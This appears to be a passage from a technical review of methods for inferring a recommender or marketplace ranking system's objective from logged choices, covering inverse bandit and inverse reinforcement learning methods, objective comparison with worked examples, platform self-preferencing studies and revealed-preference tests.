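*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) treats the hidden rewards as missing data. Its learner is a kind of Thompson sampler whose belief about the weights is a normal distribution. For each choice, the learner draws one set of weights from this belief, calculates every candidate's reward and picks a candidate by the Boltzmann rule. The observer sees the candidates' features and the choices, and tries to recover the true weights and the learner's beliefs at every step.

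An observer can learn about earlier rewards from later choices. Suppose the only feature is sport, and the learner's belief about its weight starts with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner shows a sports video and receives a reward r with noise variance 1, so its new belief has mean r/2 and variance 1/2. If it next chooses between another sports video and a video worth zero, it picks sport with probability 76% if r was 1 and 24% if r was −1 (ignoring the extra randomness of the Boltzmann rule). If the observer sees it pick sport again, the evidence favors r = 1 over r = −1 by about three to one.

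With thousands of choices, no formula gives the answer directly, so the method alternates between two steps. It starts from a guess at the true weights and the learner's initial belief. Given that guess, it samples a plausible history of rewards and the weights the learner might have drawn at each choice. Once the drawn weights are fixed, the rewards follow a normal distribution, so the method can sample them exactly. For the drawn weights, it takes two candidates from the learner's belief at that moment and favours the one that makes the recorded choice more probable. After many samples, it adjusts the guess to make the sampled histories more probable, then repeats.

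This version requires a correct model of how the learner updates. A second version assumes only that the learner's beliefs drift smoothly, and treats them as a random walk, a series of small random changes in which a large jump is very improbable. The observer doesn't have to model the rewards or how the learner uses them, but gets only a history of the learner's weights, with no estimate of the true ones. The second version may still suit investigations of a platform, because the ranking weights can change when engineers edit them as well as when the system learns.

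### Twenty-five years of liver allocation

Hüyük and colleagues applied the smooth-drift version to decisions about which patient receives a donated liver. They used the US transplant network's records of patients registered from 1995 to 2020. After removing children, incomplete records and patients who never had a transplant, they sampled 2,500 of the remaining 31,059 transplants. For each one they added two other patients from the waiting list at the time, so each decision was a choice among three people. The eight features were blood-type mismatch, age, creatinine (a measure of kidney function), dialysis, INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots), life support, bilirubin and the difference in body weight between donor and patient. They measured a feature's importance by the size of its weight as a share of the total.

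INR and creatinine were the least important features in 2000, and their importance then rose. This fits the 2002 introduction of the MELD score, which ranks patients by the severity of their liver disease and gives these two measurements the most weight. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade, as doctors used exceptions to the score more often, and rose again after a cap on those exceptions in 2015. The method had no information about these dates. Bilirubin, the third component of MELD, gained importance only from 2008. The researchers suggest that its smaller weight in the score may explain the delay.

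The match with the policy dates is encouraging, but Hüyük and colleagues warn that an analyst should know the relevant dates beforehand, and that running the method and then looking for explanations of the trends "would not be valid use". The explanation for bilirubin seems to have been found after the fact in this way. The eight features also leave out waiting time, which the researchers say elsewhere in the paper was the dominant factor before MELD. The importances for 2000 are therefore shares divided among lesser considerations, and some features may have served as proxies for waiting time.

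### Tests on seven simulated agents

To check the estimates against known answers, Hüyük and colleagues simulated seven agents making 500 allocation decisions each. They took the true weights from a regression on how long real patients survived. The table gives the error in the estimated beliefs, summed over the eight weights and averaged over time and five runs. The comparison method is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the weights stay fixed throughout the log.

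| Simulated agent | One fixed set of weights | Bayesian updates | Smooth drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights throughout | 0.252 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Thompson-type sampling | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Optimistic (upper confidence bound) | 0.241 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
| Greedy, with no deliberate exploration | 0.248 | 0.120 | 0.149 |
| Switches to the true weights halfway | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
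| Approaches the true weights steadily | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Improves, then gets worse | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

The version with Bayesian updates did best on the four agents that either updated that way or never changed, and the smooth-drift version did best on the other three. Using the wrong version can be barely better than assuming all eight weights are equal. For the agent that switched halfway, the Bayesian version's error was 0.234, compared with 0.238 for equal weights. An outsider who doesn't know how a platform learns would be safer with the smooth-drift version, because its error was never much higher than the Bayesian version's. The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard error for the fixed-weights method there was 0.24.

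Fitting the weights separately to ten pieces of the log gave large errors, around 0.4, because each piece contained only 50 choices. The smooth-drift version avoids this by estimating each period's weights partly from neighbouring periods.

The smooth-drift version can also follow an abrupt change. In another simulation, doctors allocated livers by waiting time, switched to the MELD formula for the middle third of 2,500 decisions, and then switched back. The smooth-drift version had an error of 0.308, compared with 1.158 for a single fixed set of weights. A method that searches for the dates of the changes and fits five separate periods had nearly the same error as the smooth-drift version, at 0.310. Either of these two methods would be reasonable for a platform that revises its ranking weights every few weeks.

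### Turning each choice into an inequality

Sampling thousands of possible histories is slow, and the Bayesian version also assumes that the learner updates after every choice. In *IBCB*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) propose a faster method for learners that update in batches. The chosen item must have scored at least as high as every other candidate, so each choice limits what the weights can be.

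The learner in their main case is an upper confidence bound algorithm that uses features. It estimates the weights by *ridge regression*, a form of least squares that pulls the estimates slightly towards zero. Its bonus is larger for combinations of features it has rarely shown. If it chooses item 1 over item 2, then

estimated reward of 1 + bonus of 1 ≥ estimated reward of 2 + bonus of 2

The observer can again calculate both bonuses from the log. The estimated rewards are harder to calculate because they depend on past rewards the observer never saw. Xu and colleagues replace each unseen reward with its expected value, which is the true weights multiplied by the features of the item shown. The inequality is then linear in the true weights, which are its only unknowns.

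Suppose there are two features, sport and local news, and no item has both. The learner has shown 99 sports items and 24 local ones. With a standard setting for the regression, its estimate of the sport weight is on average 99/100 of the true weight, and its estimate of the local weight is 24/25 of the true weight. If the bonus is 0.4 divided by the square root of one more than the number of showings, it is 0.04 for sport and 0.08 for local news. The learner now chooses a sports item over a local one. The inequality becomes

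0.99 × sport weight + 0.04 ≥ 0.96 × local weight + 0.08

or, after rearranging,

0.99 × sport weight − 0.96 × local weight ≥ 0.04

The learner repeats this choice throughout the batch, because nothing changes until it updates. If the batch contains 300 such choices, the count for sport rises to 399 and its bonus falls to 0.02. If the learner picks the local item in the next batch, the difference between the two weights is at most 0.06, after the same kind of small adjustment. The observer has then bracketed the difference between 0.04 and 0.06, much as the earlier methods bracketed the gap between two items.

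Many sets of weights satisfy both inequalities. Xu and colleagues choose the set with the lowest sum of squares, which a standard technique called *quadratic programming* can find quickly. In this example it gives 0.021 for sport and −0.020 for local news, but true weights of 0.50 and 0.46 would satisfy the inequalities equally well. The method has found a plausible difference between the two weights but not their levels. The negative weight on local news results from choosing the smallest weights, so it would be wrong to report that this platform penalises local news. Choices between an item with one of these features and an item with neither would help to determine the levels.

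A choice among ten items gives nine inequalities, so a log of 20,000 choices can give up to 180,000. These inequalities may contradict each other because real rewards differ from their expected values, so the solver Xu and colleagues use accepts weights that violate some of them by a small amount.

### The MovieLens test and what its scores measure

Xu and colleagues tested IBCB on a simulated recommender built from MovieLens-100K film ratings. The learner made 20 batches of 1,000 choices. Each choice was among ten films, one that the user had rated and nine picked at random. Fifty numbers described each user-film pair. A model trained on the ratings simulated the users, giving a reward of 1 only if the learner picked the film with the highest predicted rating and that prediction was above 0.5.

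The researchers scored each method in two ways. For the *replay* score, they reran the learner from the start with rewards generated by the estimated weights, and counted how often it made the same choices as it did with the true rewards. For the *final policy* score, they compared the choices implied by the estimated weights with those of the fully trained learner on later data.

| Method | Upper confidence bound learner: replay | Final policy | Thompson learner: replay | Final policy |
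|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCB | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.844 |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.864 | 0.851 | 0.870 |
| Inverse contextual bandits, on a 0.5% sample | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.721 | 0.759 |
| The learner itself, with true rewards | 0.891 | 1 | 0.868 | 1 |

IBCB came close to the ceiling of 0.891 for the upper confidence bound learner and took about 15 seconds, compared with 44 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Its lead on the final policy grew from 0.020 to 0.037 when only the first half of the log was used, which suggests that it makes better use of early exploration. The low scores in the third row are not a fair test of Hüyük and colleagues' method, which was too slow for the full log and so had only about 100 of the 20,000 choices to learn from. The method also assumes that the learner updates after every choice, which this learner didn't do.

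For the Thompson learner, IBCB did worse than the simpler method at recovering the final policy, though the difference was no larger than the typical spread between runs. IBCB replaces the random term in the inequality with its average, zero, and so treats a lucky draw as evidence that the item was better. Xu and colleagues suspect that this caused the worse result.

None of these scores measures how accurate the individual weights are. The simulated users' responses came from a separate model and depended on which other films were available, so there was no true set of 50 weights to compare with. Agreement on choices can be high even when individual weights are wrong, particularly if several features contain overlapping information. Differences in choices may also have little effect on reward. The weights in the third row matched only 77% of the trained learner's choices but yielded an average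 reward of 0.187, compared with the learner's 0.193.

The replay score also depends on a constant that an outsider would have to guess. The size of the bonus is proportional to this constant, which was 0.4 in the learner. IBCB was run without access to that value, with an assumed constant of 1. Doubling the assumed constant doubles the right-hand side of every inequality, and so doubles the smallest weights that satisfy them. This doesn't change how the weights rank items, and the final policy score stayed between 0.876 and 0.884 for constants from 0.6 to 2. The replay score, however, rose from 0.829 to 0.888 over that range. It was lowest at 0.6, the value closest to the true constant, where it was about the same as the score for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. This is perhaps because choosing the smallest weights understates them, and too large a constant compensates. IBCB's advantage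 in the replay test therefore depends partly on a favourable guess.

The test supports the claim that, given the right type of learner, an observer can use the relative weights together to predict most of the learner's choices. A large weight on one feature may not reveal what the system is rewarded for, since a feature can predict a reward without being part of it.

### Using only the end of the log

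Guha and colleagues estimate the weights from the items that their phased learner drops last. The observer selects as many of these items as there are features and assigns them all the same reward, slightly below the best item's. Ordinary least squares then gives the weights that best reproduce those rewards. The observer must know the best item and its reward, or accept rewards measured relative to it.

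The selected items must be nearly as good as the best one but differ from each other in their features, and these requirements conflict. Suppose the observer knows two items' rewards to within 0.01 each, and the items differ in only one feature. The error in that feature's weight is at most 0.04 if the items differ by 0.5 on it, but could be 0.4 if they differ by only 0.05. If all the near-best items in a catalogue closely resemble each other, the estimated weights may be useless, however long the log is.

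Guha and colleagues summarise the shape of the catalogue around the best item in a single number, ω. A higher value means items can differ more from the best one without losing much reward. The error shrinks in proportion to T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)), where T is the length of the log. With ω = 2, halving the error takes a log 16 times as long. As ω grows, the required length approaches four times the original, and no method can do better than that. The proof assumes there is a suitable item in every required direction. With 50 features, that means 50 films almost as good as the best one, and a real catalogue may not have them.

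Kong and colleagues, who also rely on late choices, look for the weights whose top-ranked item differs from the learner's actual choice as seldom as possible. The learner's remaining mistakes act like wrong labels in the data, and a short calculation shows how much harm they can do. If the learner errs at most a fraction η of the time, then

share of situations where the fitted rule is wrong ≤ extra disagreement / (1 − 2η)

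The extra disagreement is how much more often the fitted rule differs from the learner's choices than a perfect rule would. With η = 0.2 and an extra disagreement of 3 percentage points, the fitted rule picks the wrong item in at most 5% of situations. With η = 0.45 and the same extra disagreement, it could pick the wrong item in up to 30%. The observer can lower η by discarding more of the early log, but this leaves fewer choices to fit.

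Many sets of weights can produce the same ranking, so the method is better at predicting what a settled system will recommend than at measuring how much more weight it puts on one feature than another.

### Systems that plan over a session

A bandit treats each recommendation separately, but some recommenders optimize the total reward of a session. Such a system might show a short clip that has a low immediate reward but tends to keep people watching. An observer who analyzed each choice separately would wrongly conclude that the clip itself had a high reward.

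Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), infer the reward from how the policy changes between updates. They assume that the learner moves its policy in the direction that raises total reward fastest, which mathematicians call the *gradient*. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each update follows the equation

change in policy settings = learning rate × effect of the settings on the features × weights

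The observer looks for the weights that best explain the changes. Suppose a policy has two settings, one for long videos and one for live streams. Raising the first by one unit would add 2 minutes of watching and 1 advertisement to an average session. Raising the second would add 1 minute and 3 advertisements. With a learning rate of 0.01, one update raises the first setting by 0.03 and the second by 0.04. The weights must therefore satisfy

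2 × minutes weight + 1 × advertisements weight = 3

1 × minutes weight + 3 × advertisements weight = 4

Both weights are 1, so an extra advertisement counts as much as an extra minute. An observer who didn't know the learning rate could still infer that the weights were equal. The calculation would fail if both settings affected minutes and advertisements in the same proportion, because the two equations would then give the same information.

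In practice the observer sees the system's behaviour but not its settings. The method, called LOGEL, first fits a policy to the sessions recorded before each update, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and estimating the weights. The effects of the settings must also be estimated from the recorded sessions. Ramponi and colleagues prove that noise in these estimates can leave an error that remains however many updates the observer sees, although it did little harm in their experiments.

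The method was tested on a simulated grid with five kinds of square, each with its own reward. When the observer could see the policy settings and had enough sessions to estimate the effects well, the method recovered the weights from a single update. When the settings were hidden, it still recovered the weights for four different learners, including some that don't follow the gradient. On two simulated robots, it found rewards good enough to train a new controller, though one robot's new controller learned more slowly.

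A weighted sum may be too simple for some rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) represent the reward with a neural network instead. Because a few steps give little information about a policy that keeps changing, they group 15 successive runs into a bundle and fit one policy to each bundle. Larger bundles contain more data but mix policies that differ more.

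On a 7 × 7 grid, a policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 points on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The inferred reward had roughly the right shape after 750 of the 5,000 runs, so the observer needn't wait for the agent to finish learning. The estimates varied most for the squares the agent rarely visited. The observer had to know the learning rate, and one poor guess about the size of the agent's network lowered the average score to 46.9.

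The paper's theoretical guarantee adds little to these results. One term in its limit on the policy error is the difference between successive policies multiplied by about 56,000 under the experiment's settings. The error can't exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee is uninformative unless successive policies differ by less than about 0.00002 in the probability they give to any set of actions.

Neither paper tests a recommender, and inferring the weights of a deployed one would be much harder. The observer can see all 49 squares of a grid, whereas a recommender's situation includes the user's history and whatever the platform has inferred from it. The method would also attribute every change in behaviour to learning, including those caused by new videos, new users or an engineer's edit. The method might work for a platform that gave auditors successive saved versions of its model, since they could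 then read the changes in the settings directly.

### Inverse reinforcement learning for building recommenders

Much of the work that combines inverse reinforcement learning with recommendation aims to find a reward for training a recommender by reinforcement learning, rather than to infer the objective of a deployed one. Writing a reward by hand is difficult. Engineers might give 0.2 for a click and 1 for a purchase, for example, without much reason for either number. Inferring the reward from recorded behaviour avoids this guesswork.

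Chen, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Inverse Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Recommendation*, train two networks against each other. The first makes recommendations, and the second learns to distinguish them from examples of expert behaviour. The recommender receives a bonus when the second network classifies its choices as the expert's. In VirtualTB, a simulator of online shopping, the recommender had a higher click rate than the alternatives the researchers tried.

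Liu, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Batch Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned the reward and the recommender together from logged shopping sessions, without new experiments on users. They used the inferred reward to improve recommendations, and the gains were small. The item a user clicked was among the recommender's top five 33.1% of the time on one dataset and 27.5% on another, compared with 32.8% and 26.6% for the best alternatives.

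The method of Liu and colleagues would not work as an audit because, as they acknowledge, many rewards can explain the same recommendations. An engineer can use any of these rewards that trains a good recommender, but an investigator needs to know which one the original system used. In the basic form of the method, the reward for showing an item is the logarithm of the ratio of that choice's frequency in the logged data to its frequency under the new recommender. If a choice makes up 4% of the logged data and 2% of the new recommender's output, its reward is log 2, or 0.69, and the recommender learns to make it more often. Once the two frequencies match for every choice, every reward is zero, whether the original system was optimized for clicks, watch time or revenue.

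## Telling which outcome the system is rewarded for

If a shop's recommender assigns a higher value to coats than to socks, the reason could be clicks, sales, profit or a deal with a coat supplier. To find out which, an observer has to compare the values inferred from the logs with outcomes measured separately, such as how often people click on each item and how much they spend.

### Comparing candidate objectives

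The comparison starts with a list of outcomes that could plausibly be the system's reward. For a video app, these might be clicks, minutes watched, likes and advertising revenue. For marketplaces, Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, note that research mostly considers two, the platform's total revenue and the benefit to consumers. Reimers and Waldfogel (2025), in *The Efficiency Effects of Platform Ranking Regulation*, give a longer list of what a ranking might depend on: an item's appeal to buyers, its price, the profit margin, the platform's commission and whether the platform sells the item itself. The comparison can only pick the best candidate on the list, so if the true objective is missing, it will pick something correlated with that objective instead.

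The observer then estimates each item's expected outcome under each candidate. Random traffic is the best source, because the system hasn't chosen who sees each item or where. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2021) uses randomly ordered hotel lists from the travel site Expedia to measure the effect of position. Moving a hotel from the middle of an average list to the top raised its click rate by about 1.8 percentage points, or 40% of the average rate. If the observer ignores this effect, almost any ranking will look as if it were designed to maximise clicks, because whatever a site puts at the top gets more of them.

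With these estimates, the observer can fit the recovered values. For a mixture of clicks and revenue, the equation is

value of an item = constant + scale × (expected clicks + λ × expected revenue)

where λ is the number of clicks that the system treats as equal to one unit of revenue. If λ is zero, the system pursues clicks alone, and as λ grows, revenue dominates. The equation needs a constant and a scale because choices often don't determine either. An observer who has only the choices can put the right-hand side into the Boltzmann formula and look for the λ that makes the choices most likely.

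Finally, the observer tests each fitted candidate on choices not used in the fitting. A mixture of clicks and revenue has an extra adjustable number, so it always fits the original choices at least as well as either alone, but it will predict new choices better only if the system combines the two. Setting aside a random tenth of the log is a weak test because the same items will appear in both parts. Setting aside whole items, or a later period in which some prices have changed, is better.

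### An example with five items

Suppose a shop can recommend five items and every click leads to a purchase, so an item's revenue per impression is its click rate times its price.

| Item | Click rate | Price | Revenue per impression | Place by clicks | Place by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10 | 0.60 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5% | 10 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4% | 10 | 0.40 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3% | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 5 |
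| E | 2% | 40 | 0.80 | 5 | 1 |

A log that covers only A to D, however long, cannot distinguish a system rewarded for clicks from one rewarded for revenue. Every purchase brings in 10, so a system that measured revenue in units of 10 would receive the same rewards as one that counted clicks. Only E separates the two, because it ranks last by clicks and first by revenue.

If the system is rewarded for a mixture of outcomes, E's rank among the other items limits λ to a range. For example, E ranks above D when 0.02 + 0.80λ > 0.03 + 0.30λ, or λ > 0.02.

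| E's place in the system's order | Value of one unit of revenue, in clicks |
|---|---|
| Fifth | Less than 0.02 |
| Fourth | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Third | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| First | More than 0.2 |

The recovered gaps give a more precise answer than the order alone. If the gap between A and E is 1.5 times the gap between A and B, with A ahead of both, then λ is 0.071, so the system weights one click the same as 14 units of revenue.

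The example also shows why it helps to set aside whole items. Suppose the system follows the Boltzmann rule and shows A 62% of the time when only A and B are available. If an observer fits the click and revenue candidates using only items A through D, the two candidates predict identical choices among those items. But when only A and E are available, the click candidate predicts that the system will show E 12% of the time, and the revenue candidate predicts 73%.

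This assumes that the observer knows E's click rate. With 1,000 random impressions of each item, the standard error of E's revenue is about 0.18 and that of A's is about 0.08. E's lead of 0.20 over A is about the size of the error in the difference, so the observer couldn't be confident that E earns more. With 10,000 impressions of each, the lead would be more than three times the error. Expensive items that few people buy are often the most informative about a system's objective, but their outcomes are the hardest to measure.

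### Other explanations for an item's exposure

Items like E may be rare in a real catalogue. In a paper revised in March 2026, Greminger tested how much the objectives conflict in practice, using 166,039 hotel searches on Expedia from 2012 and 2013. Expedia had ordered the hotels at random in about 30% of the searches. Greminger used these random lists to model how people scroll, click and book, then designed one ranking to benefit consumers and another to raise revenue. The table compares each of these rankings, and Expedia's own, with a random order.

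| Change from a random order | Expedia's ranking | Ranking for consumers | Ranking for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.4% | +5.9% | +10.5% |
| Number of bookings | +1.8% | +12.1% | +9.8% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.4% | −5.5% | +0.7% |
| Benefit to each consumer who books | +$2.15 | +$12.20 | +$9.30 |

Both designed rankings improve revenue, bookings and consumer benefit, because appealing hotels gain the most bookings from being ranked high. An observer who found that a ranking benefits consumers therefore couldn't rule out revenue as its objective. The average price is more useful for telling the two rankings apart, since it falls under one and rises slightly under the other.

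These figures depend on the model of how people search. Greminger notes that Ursu (2018) and Compiani and colleagues (2024) found larger conflicts between revenue and consumer benefit in the same data. Their models assume that people see the whole list at once, while Greminger's assumes that they discover hotels by scrolling. Greminger's model better matches the fall in bookings down the page, which is a good reason to prefer it here. An observer should still check whether using a different model changes which objective fits best.

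Exploration can make a system that is rewarded for clicks look as if it is rewarded for revenue. Suppose an upper confidence bound learner adds a bonus of 1/√n to each item's click rate, where n is the number of times it has shown the item. It has shown A 10,000 times and E, which is new, 100 times. A's score is 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07, and E's is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. The learner will keep choosing E over A until it has shown E about 400 times. An observer whose log ended before then would see the system favor E, the most expensive item, and could conclude that it is rewarded for revenue. The observer can avoid this mistake by subtracting the bonus, if its size is known, or by checking whether E's advantage shrinks as E is shown more often.

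Fairness rules and business rules also affect exposure. A marketplace might guarantee new sellers a share of impressions, or a hidden filter might remove E's competitors. Advertising is a particularly common influence on exposure. *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising* (Yu, 2024) finds that the first page of an Amazon search usually has 60 places, of which 12 go to sellers who pay for them. The top sponsored products cost 16% more than comparable unsponsored ones. An observer who didn't separate sponsored from unsponsored products would overestimate how much Amazon's ranking algorithm favours high prices.

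A price change can help distinguish a rule from an objective. If E's price fell from 40 to 10 and its click rate stayed the same, its revenue per impression would fall to 0.20, and a system that optimized for revenue would move it from first place to last. A rule that guaranteed E's seller the top place would keep E first.

Items can also differ in how often users give them feedback the system can record. Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?*, study a platform whose only objective is the user's benefit. Each item in their model has a fixed feedback rate, the probability that the platform learns the user's reaction after showing the item. They prove that changing this rate can affect how often the platform shows an item, even when the item's benefit to the user stays the same.

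Whether a higher feedback rate raises or lowers an inferior item's impressions depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose an elimination learner needs 100 reactions before it drops an inferior item. If half of viewers react to a controversial video, the learner drops it after about 200 impressions. If only a tenth react to an equally poor educational video, the learner drops it after about 1,000. An observer who compared impressions would conclude that the system favours educational content. Dai and colleagues describe another elimination learner that shows an inferior item more often if its feedback rate is higher, and a method that keeps the number of impressions almost the same. The average regret of all three approaches zero over time, so an observer can't tell from good performance which pattern to expect.

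The paper doesn't measure the size of this effect on a real platform, but it shows that an observer can't infer a reward for controversy just because controversial posts appear often. Comparing posts with similar feedback rates would be a fairer test. Like late results, missing reactions also distort any uncertainty estimate calculated from the number of impressions.

### Whether marketplace rankings favour consumers or revenue

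Economists have used similar comparisons to study marketplaces. *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2023) examines Amazon's Kindle Daily Deals, a page that promotes about 50 ebooks a day in a fixed order. It uses 76 daily lists collected from April to July 2022. Amazon had published about one sixth of the titles.

In their model, a title's sales at a given place on the page are roughly proportional to e^utility, where utility is its appeal to buyers at its current price. Revenue is price multiplied by sales, and its logarithm is therefore ln(price) + utility, plus a constant. This suggests a simple formula for the ranking:

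score = a × ln(price) + b × utility + c × (1 if Amazon published the title, otherwise 0)

If a and b are equal and c is zero, the ranking very nearly maximises revenue. If a and c are zero, it maximises *consumer surplus*, the benefit buyers receive beyond what they pay. A positive c means that Amazon's own titles appear higher than their price and appeal justify. The researchers separated a title's appeal from the effect of its place on the page by using titles that Amazon had promoted on several days in different places.

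The fitted weights were 3.8 for price, 19.3 for utility and 12.7 for Amazon's own titles. Price had a fifth of the weight of utility, so the ranking was closer to the one best for consumers. With c set to zero, the ranking would have achieved 98.9% of the highest possible consumer surplus and 90.2% of the highest possible revenue. For Expedia, the same method gave 97.6% and 87.8%.

The advantage for Amazon's own titles was large. Dividing 12.7 by 19.3 gives 0.66, and e^0.66 is about 1.9, so an Amazon title ranked as high as a rival title that had the same price but would sell almost twice as well. The average rank of Amazon's titles was 17.5, and it would have been 41.1 if c had been zero. The researchers estimate that the advantage reduced consumer surplus by 3.3% and total revenue by 5.3%.

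A high weight on utility is weak evidence that Amazon designed the ranking to benefit consumers. In this model, the best ranking for consumers lists titles in order of expected sales, so a company that only wanted to sell as many books as possible would choose the same order. Greminger found a similar result for hotels, where one ranking worked well for both consumer benefit and the number of bookings.

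The advantage for Amazon's titles also has more than one explanation. Reimers and Waldfogel (2025) point out that a platform earns only a commission on another seller's product but the whole margin on its own. Suppose two ebooks sell for 10 each and cost nothing to produce, and the commission is 15%. The platform earns 1.50 from a sale of the other seller's book and 10 from a sale of its own. A system that maximised the platform's income would rank its own book higher without any separate rule favouring it. If every other seller paid the same commission, an observer couldn't tell whether the system followed such a rule or maximised income. Outsiders often don't know the commissions or production costs that would help them tell the two apart.

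Reimers and Waldfogel also had to estimate sales from Amazon's bestseller ranks, and those estimates may not count borrowing through Amazon's subscription service consistently. Almost all of Amazon's own titles were in that service, so the estimates of their appeal may be wrong. Reimers and Waldfogel describe the results as more useful for illustrating the method than for judging the platforms.

Two simpler tests check only whether the platform favours its own products. One compares their positions with those of other products that have similar visible characteristics. The other, an *outcome-based test*, compares the sales of products in the same position. If the platform's products sell worse, the platform has ranked them too high. Haupt (2026) argues in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* that outcome-based measures make the right comparison when researchers can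 estimate what would have happened under other rankings, for example from randomised exposure.

Reimers and Waldfogel compared the tests in simulations where the platform knew something about product quality that the researcher didn't. The outcome-based test was correct in 98% of cases and the comparison of characteristics in 78%. When there was no favouritism, the comparison of characteristics was correct only 13% of the time. But these simulations gave the outcome-based test an advantage, because the platform's objective, apart from any favouritism, was the number of sales, which the test also measured. If a platform pursued commission income instead, products with high commissions would sell worse than others in the same position, and the test would indicate favouritism.

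The tests can even give opposite results. Using data from Spotify's New Music Friday playlists in 2017, Reimers and Waldfogel found that songs from major record labels were ranked 1.2 places higher than their characteristics would justify, but 4.2 places lower than their streams would justify. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021), in *Playlisting Favorites*, had already applied an outcome-based test to these playlists and concluded that they favoured independent labels. That conclusion assumes that Spotify's curators were trying to predict streams. If they also wanted to introduce listeners to unfamiliar artists, the result could reflect that goal instead.

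Yu infers Amazon's objective from its commission rate rather than from its ranking. The model treats the objective as a weighted mixture of commissions, advertising revenue, consumer surplus and sellers' profits, and assumes that Amazon chose the rate to maximise this mixture. This can reveal aims that a ranking algorithm doesn't include, such as keeping sellers on the platform. But assuming that one rate is optimal gives only one equation, which can determine only one unknown weight unless further assumptions fix the others. The method also relies on Amazon having chosen the best rate for its aims, which an investigator might want to check.

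Most of these methods treat prices as fixed, but sellers may respond to the ranking. In simulations by Xu, Lee and Tan, where learning algorithms set sellers' prices, a recommender that maximised revenue led to higher prices than one that maximised consumer benefit. Expensive items could therefore be prominent partly because sellers raised their prices in response to the ranking. Some evidence suggests that this matters less for Amazon's own brands. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in a later version of their paper on platform bias, cite a study of Amazon after the EU designated it a "gatekeeper", which bars it from favouring its own products in rankings. Amazon's brands fell 10 places in its search results, but their prices didn't change relative to those of other products.

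### Testing whether any objective fits

Comparing candidate objectives will produce a winner even if the system isn't maximising anything consistently. *Revealed-preference* tests, which economists developed to study shoppers, check for consistency without a list of candidates. Suppose a shopper buys one basket when another is cheaper. The shopper must prefer the first basket, because the second would have left money for something more. If later purchases imply the opposite preference, no single objective can explain all the purchases.

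*Afriat's theorem*, from 1967, makes this exact. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies it to machines. For each purchase k, the analyst looks for a utility u and a positive number λ, the value of an extra unit of budget, such that for every other purchase s

u of s ≤ u of k + λ of k × (cost of s − cost of k, both at the prices of purchase k)

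Some objective that always increases with more of any good explains all the purchases if and only if such numbers exist. By the same theorem, the numbers exist exactly when the purchases satisfy *cyclic consistency*, meaning that the implied preferences never form a loop containing a strict preference.

For a recommender, screen space could act as the budget and the space each item takes up as its price. Suppose an app has two blocks to fill, and an item's size depends on the device.

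| Device | Blocks per video | Blocks per news story | Blocks per product | What the app shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 2 | 1 | 3 | One video |
| Tablet | 3 | 2 | 1 | One news story |
| Television | 1 | 3 | 2 | One product |

On the phone, the app shows a video although a news story would have left a block free, so it must rank the video above the news story. On the tablet it ranks the news story above the product, and on the television it ranks the product above the video. Any two of these rankings are compatible, but all three form a loop. The inequalities give the same result, because they require the news story's utility to be lower than the video's, the product's lower than the news story's, and the video's lower than the product's, which is impossible. If the app had shown two videos on the television, its choices would have passed the test.

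Other quantities could serve as prices, such as the seconds each item takes from a session of fixed length, or the licence fee for each showing. These prices must vary to give the test something to compare, and the budget must actually limit the system's choices. When the system picks one item from a candidate set, the set can replace the budget, and prices are unnecessary. A system that strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A when choosing between each pair has no consistent order of preference.

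Failing the test doesn't prove that a recommender has no objective. A system can also fail because its estimates change as it gathers data, or because it is randomised and sometimes picks an item other than the one it scores highest. The app in the example might also have different objectives for different devices. Krishnamurthy describes statistical versions of the test for noisy observations, but analysts using them still need to distinguish learning from a change of objective.

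Passing a revealed-preference test shows little about what the system is rewarded for. Afriat's theorem recovers only an order of preference, since any transformation of the utility that preserves the order fits the data equally well. The observer would still need to compare candidate outcomes to tell which one is rewarded.

*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) applies a revealed-preference test to YouTube's users rather than its recommender. It groups videos by category or by features such as their thumbnails and descriptions, and treats the people who watched and commented on each group, about 3,500 viewers, as a single decision-maker. This decision-maker's actions are the number of comments and the balance of likes and dislikes, and it responds to a video's popularity, measured by views.

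The test allowed for limited attention by subtracting a penalty for gathering information about a video. Most groups' behaviour was consistent with maximising some utility minus this penalty, and they preferred to comment on videos that seemed popular. The penalty makes the test easier to pass, because it can explain choices that would otherwise look inconsistent. The study contains no evidence about YouTube's own objective, since the data don't include the recommender's choices.

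## Tests on deployed systems and on systems whose objective is known

A method can fit a recommender's choices well and still infer the wrong objective. Researchers can check for this error by testing the method on a system whose objective they already know. They have done this many times with learners they programmed themselves. None of the inverse-bandit papers described so far did it with a company's live recommender, so their error rates may not apply to such systems.

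### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

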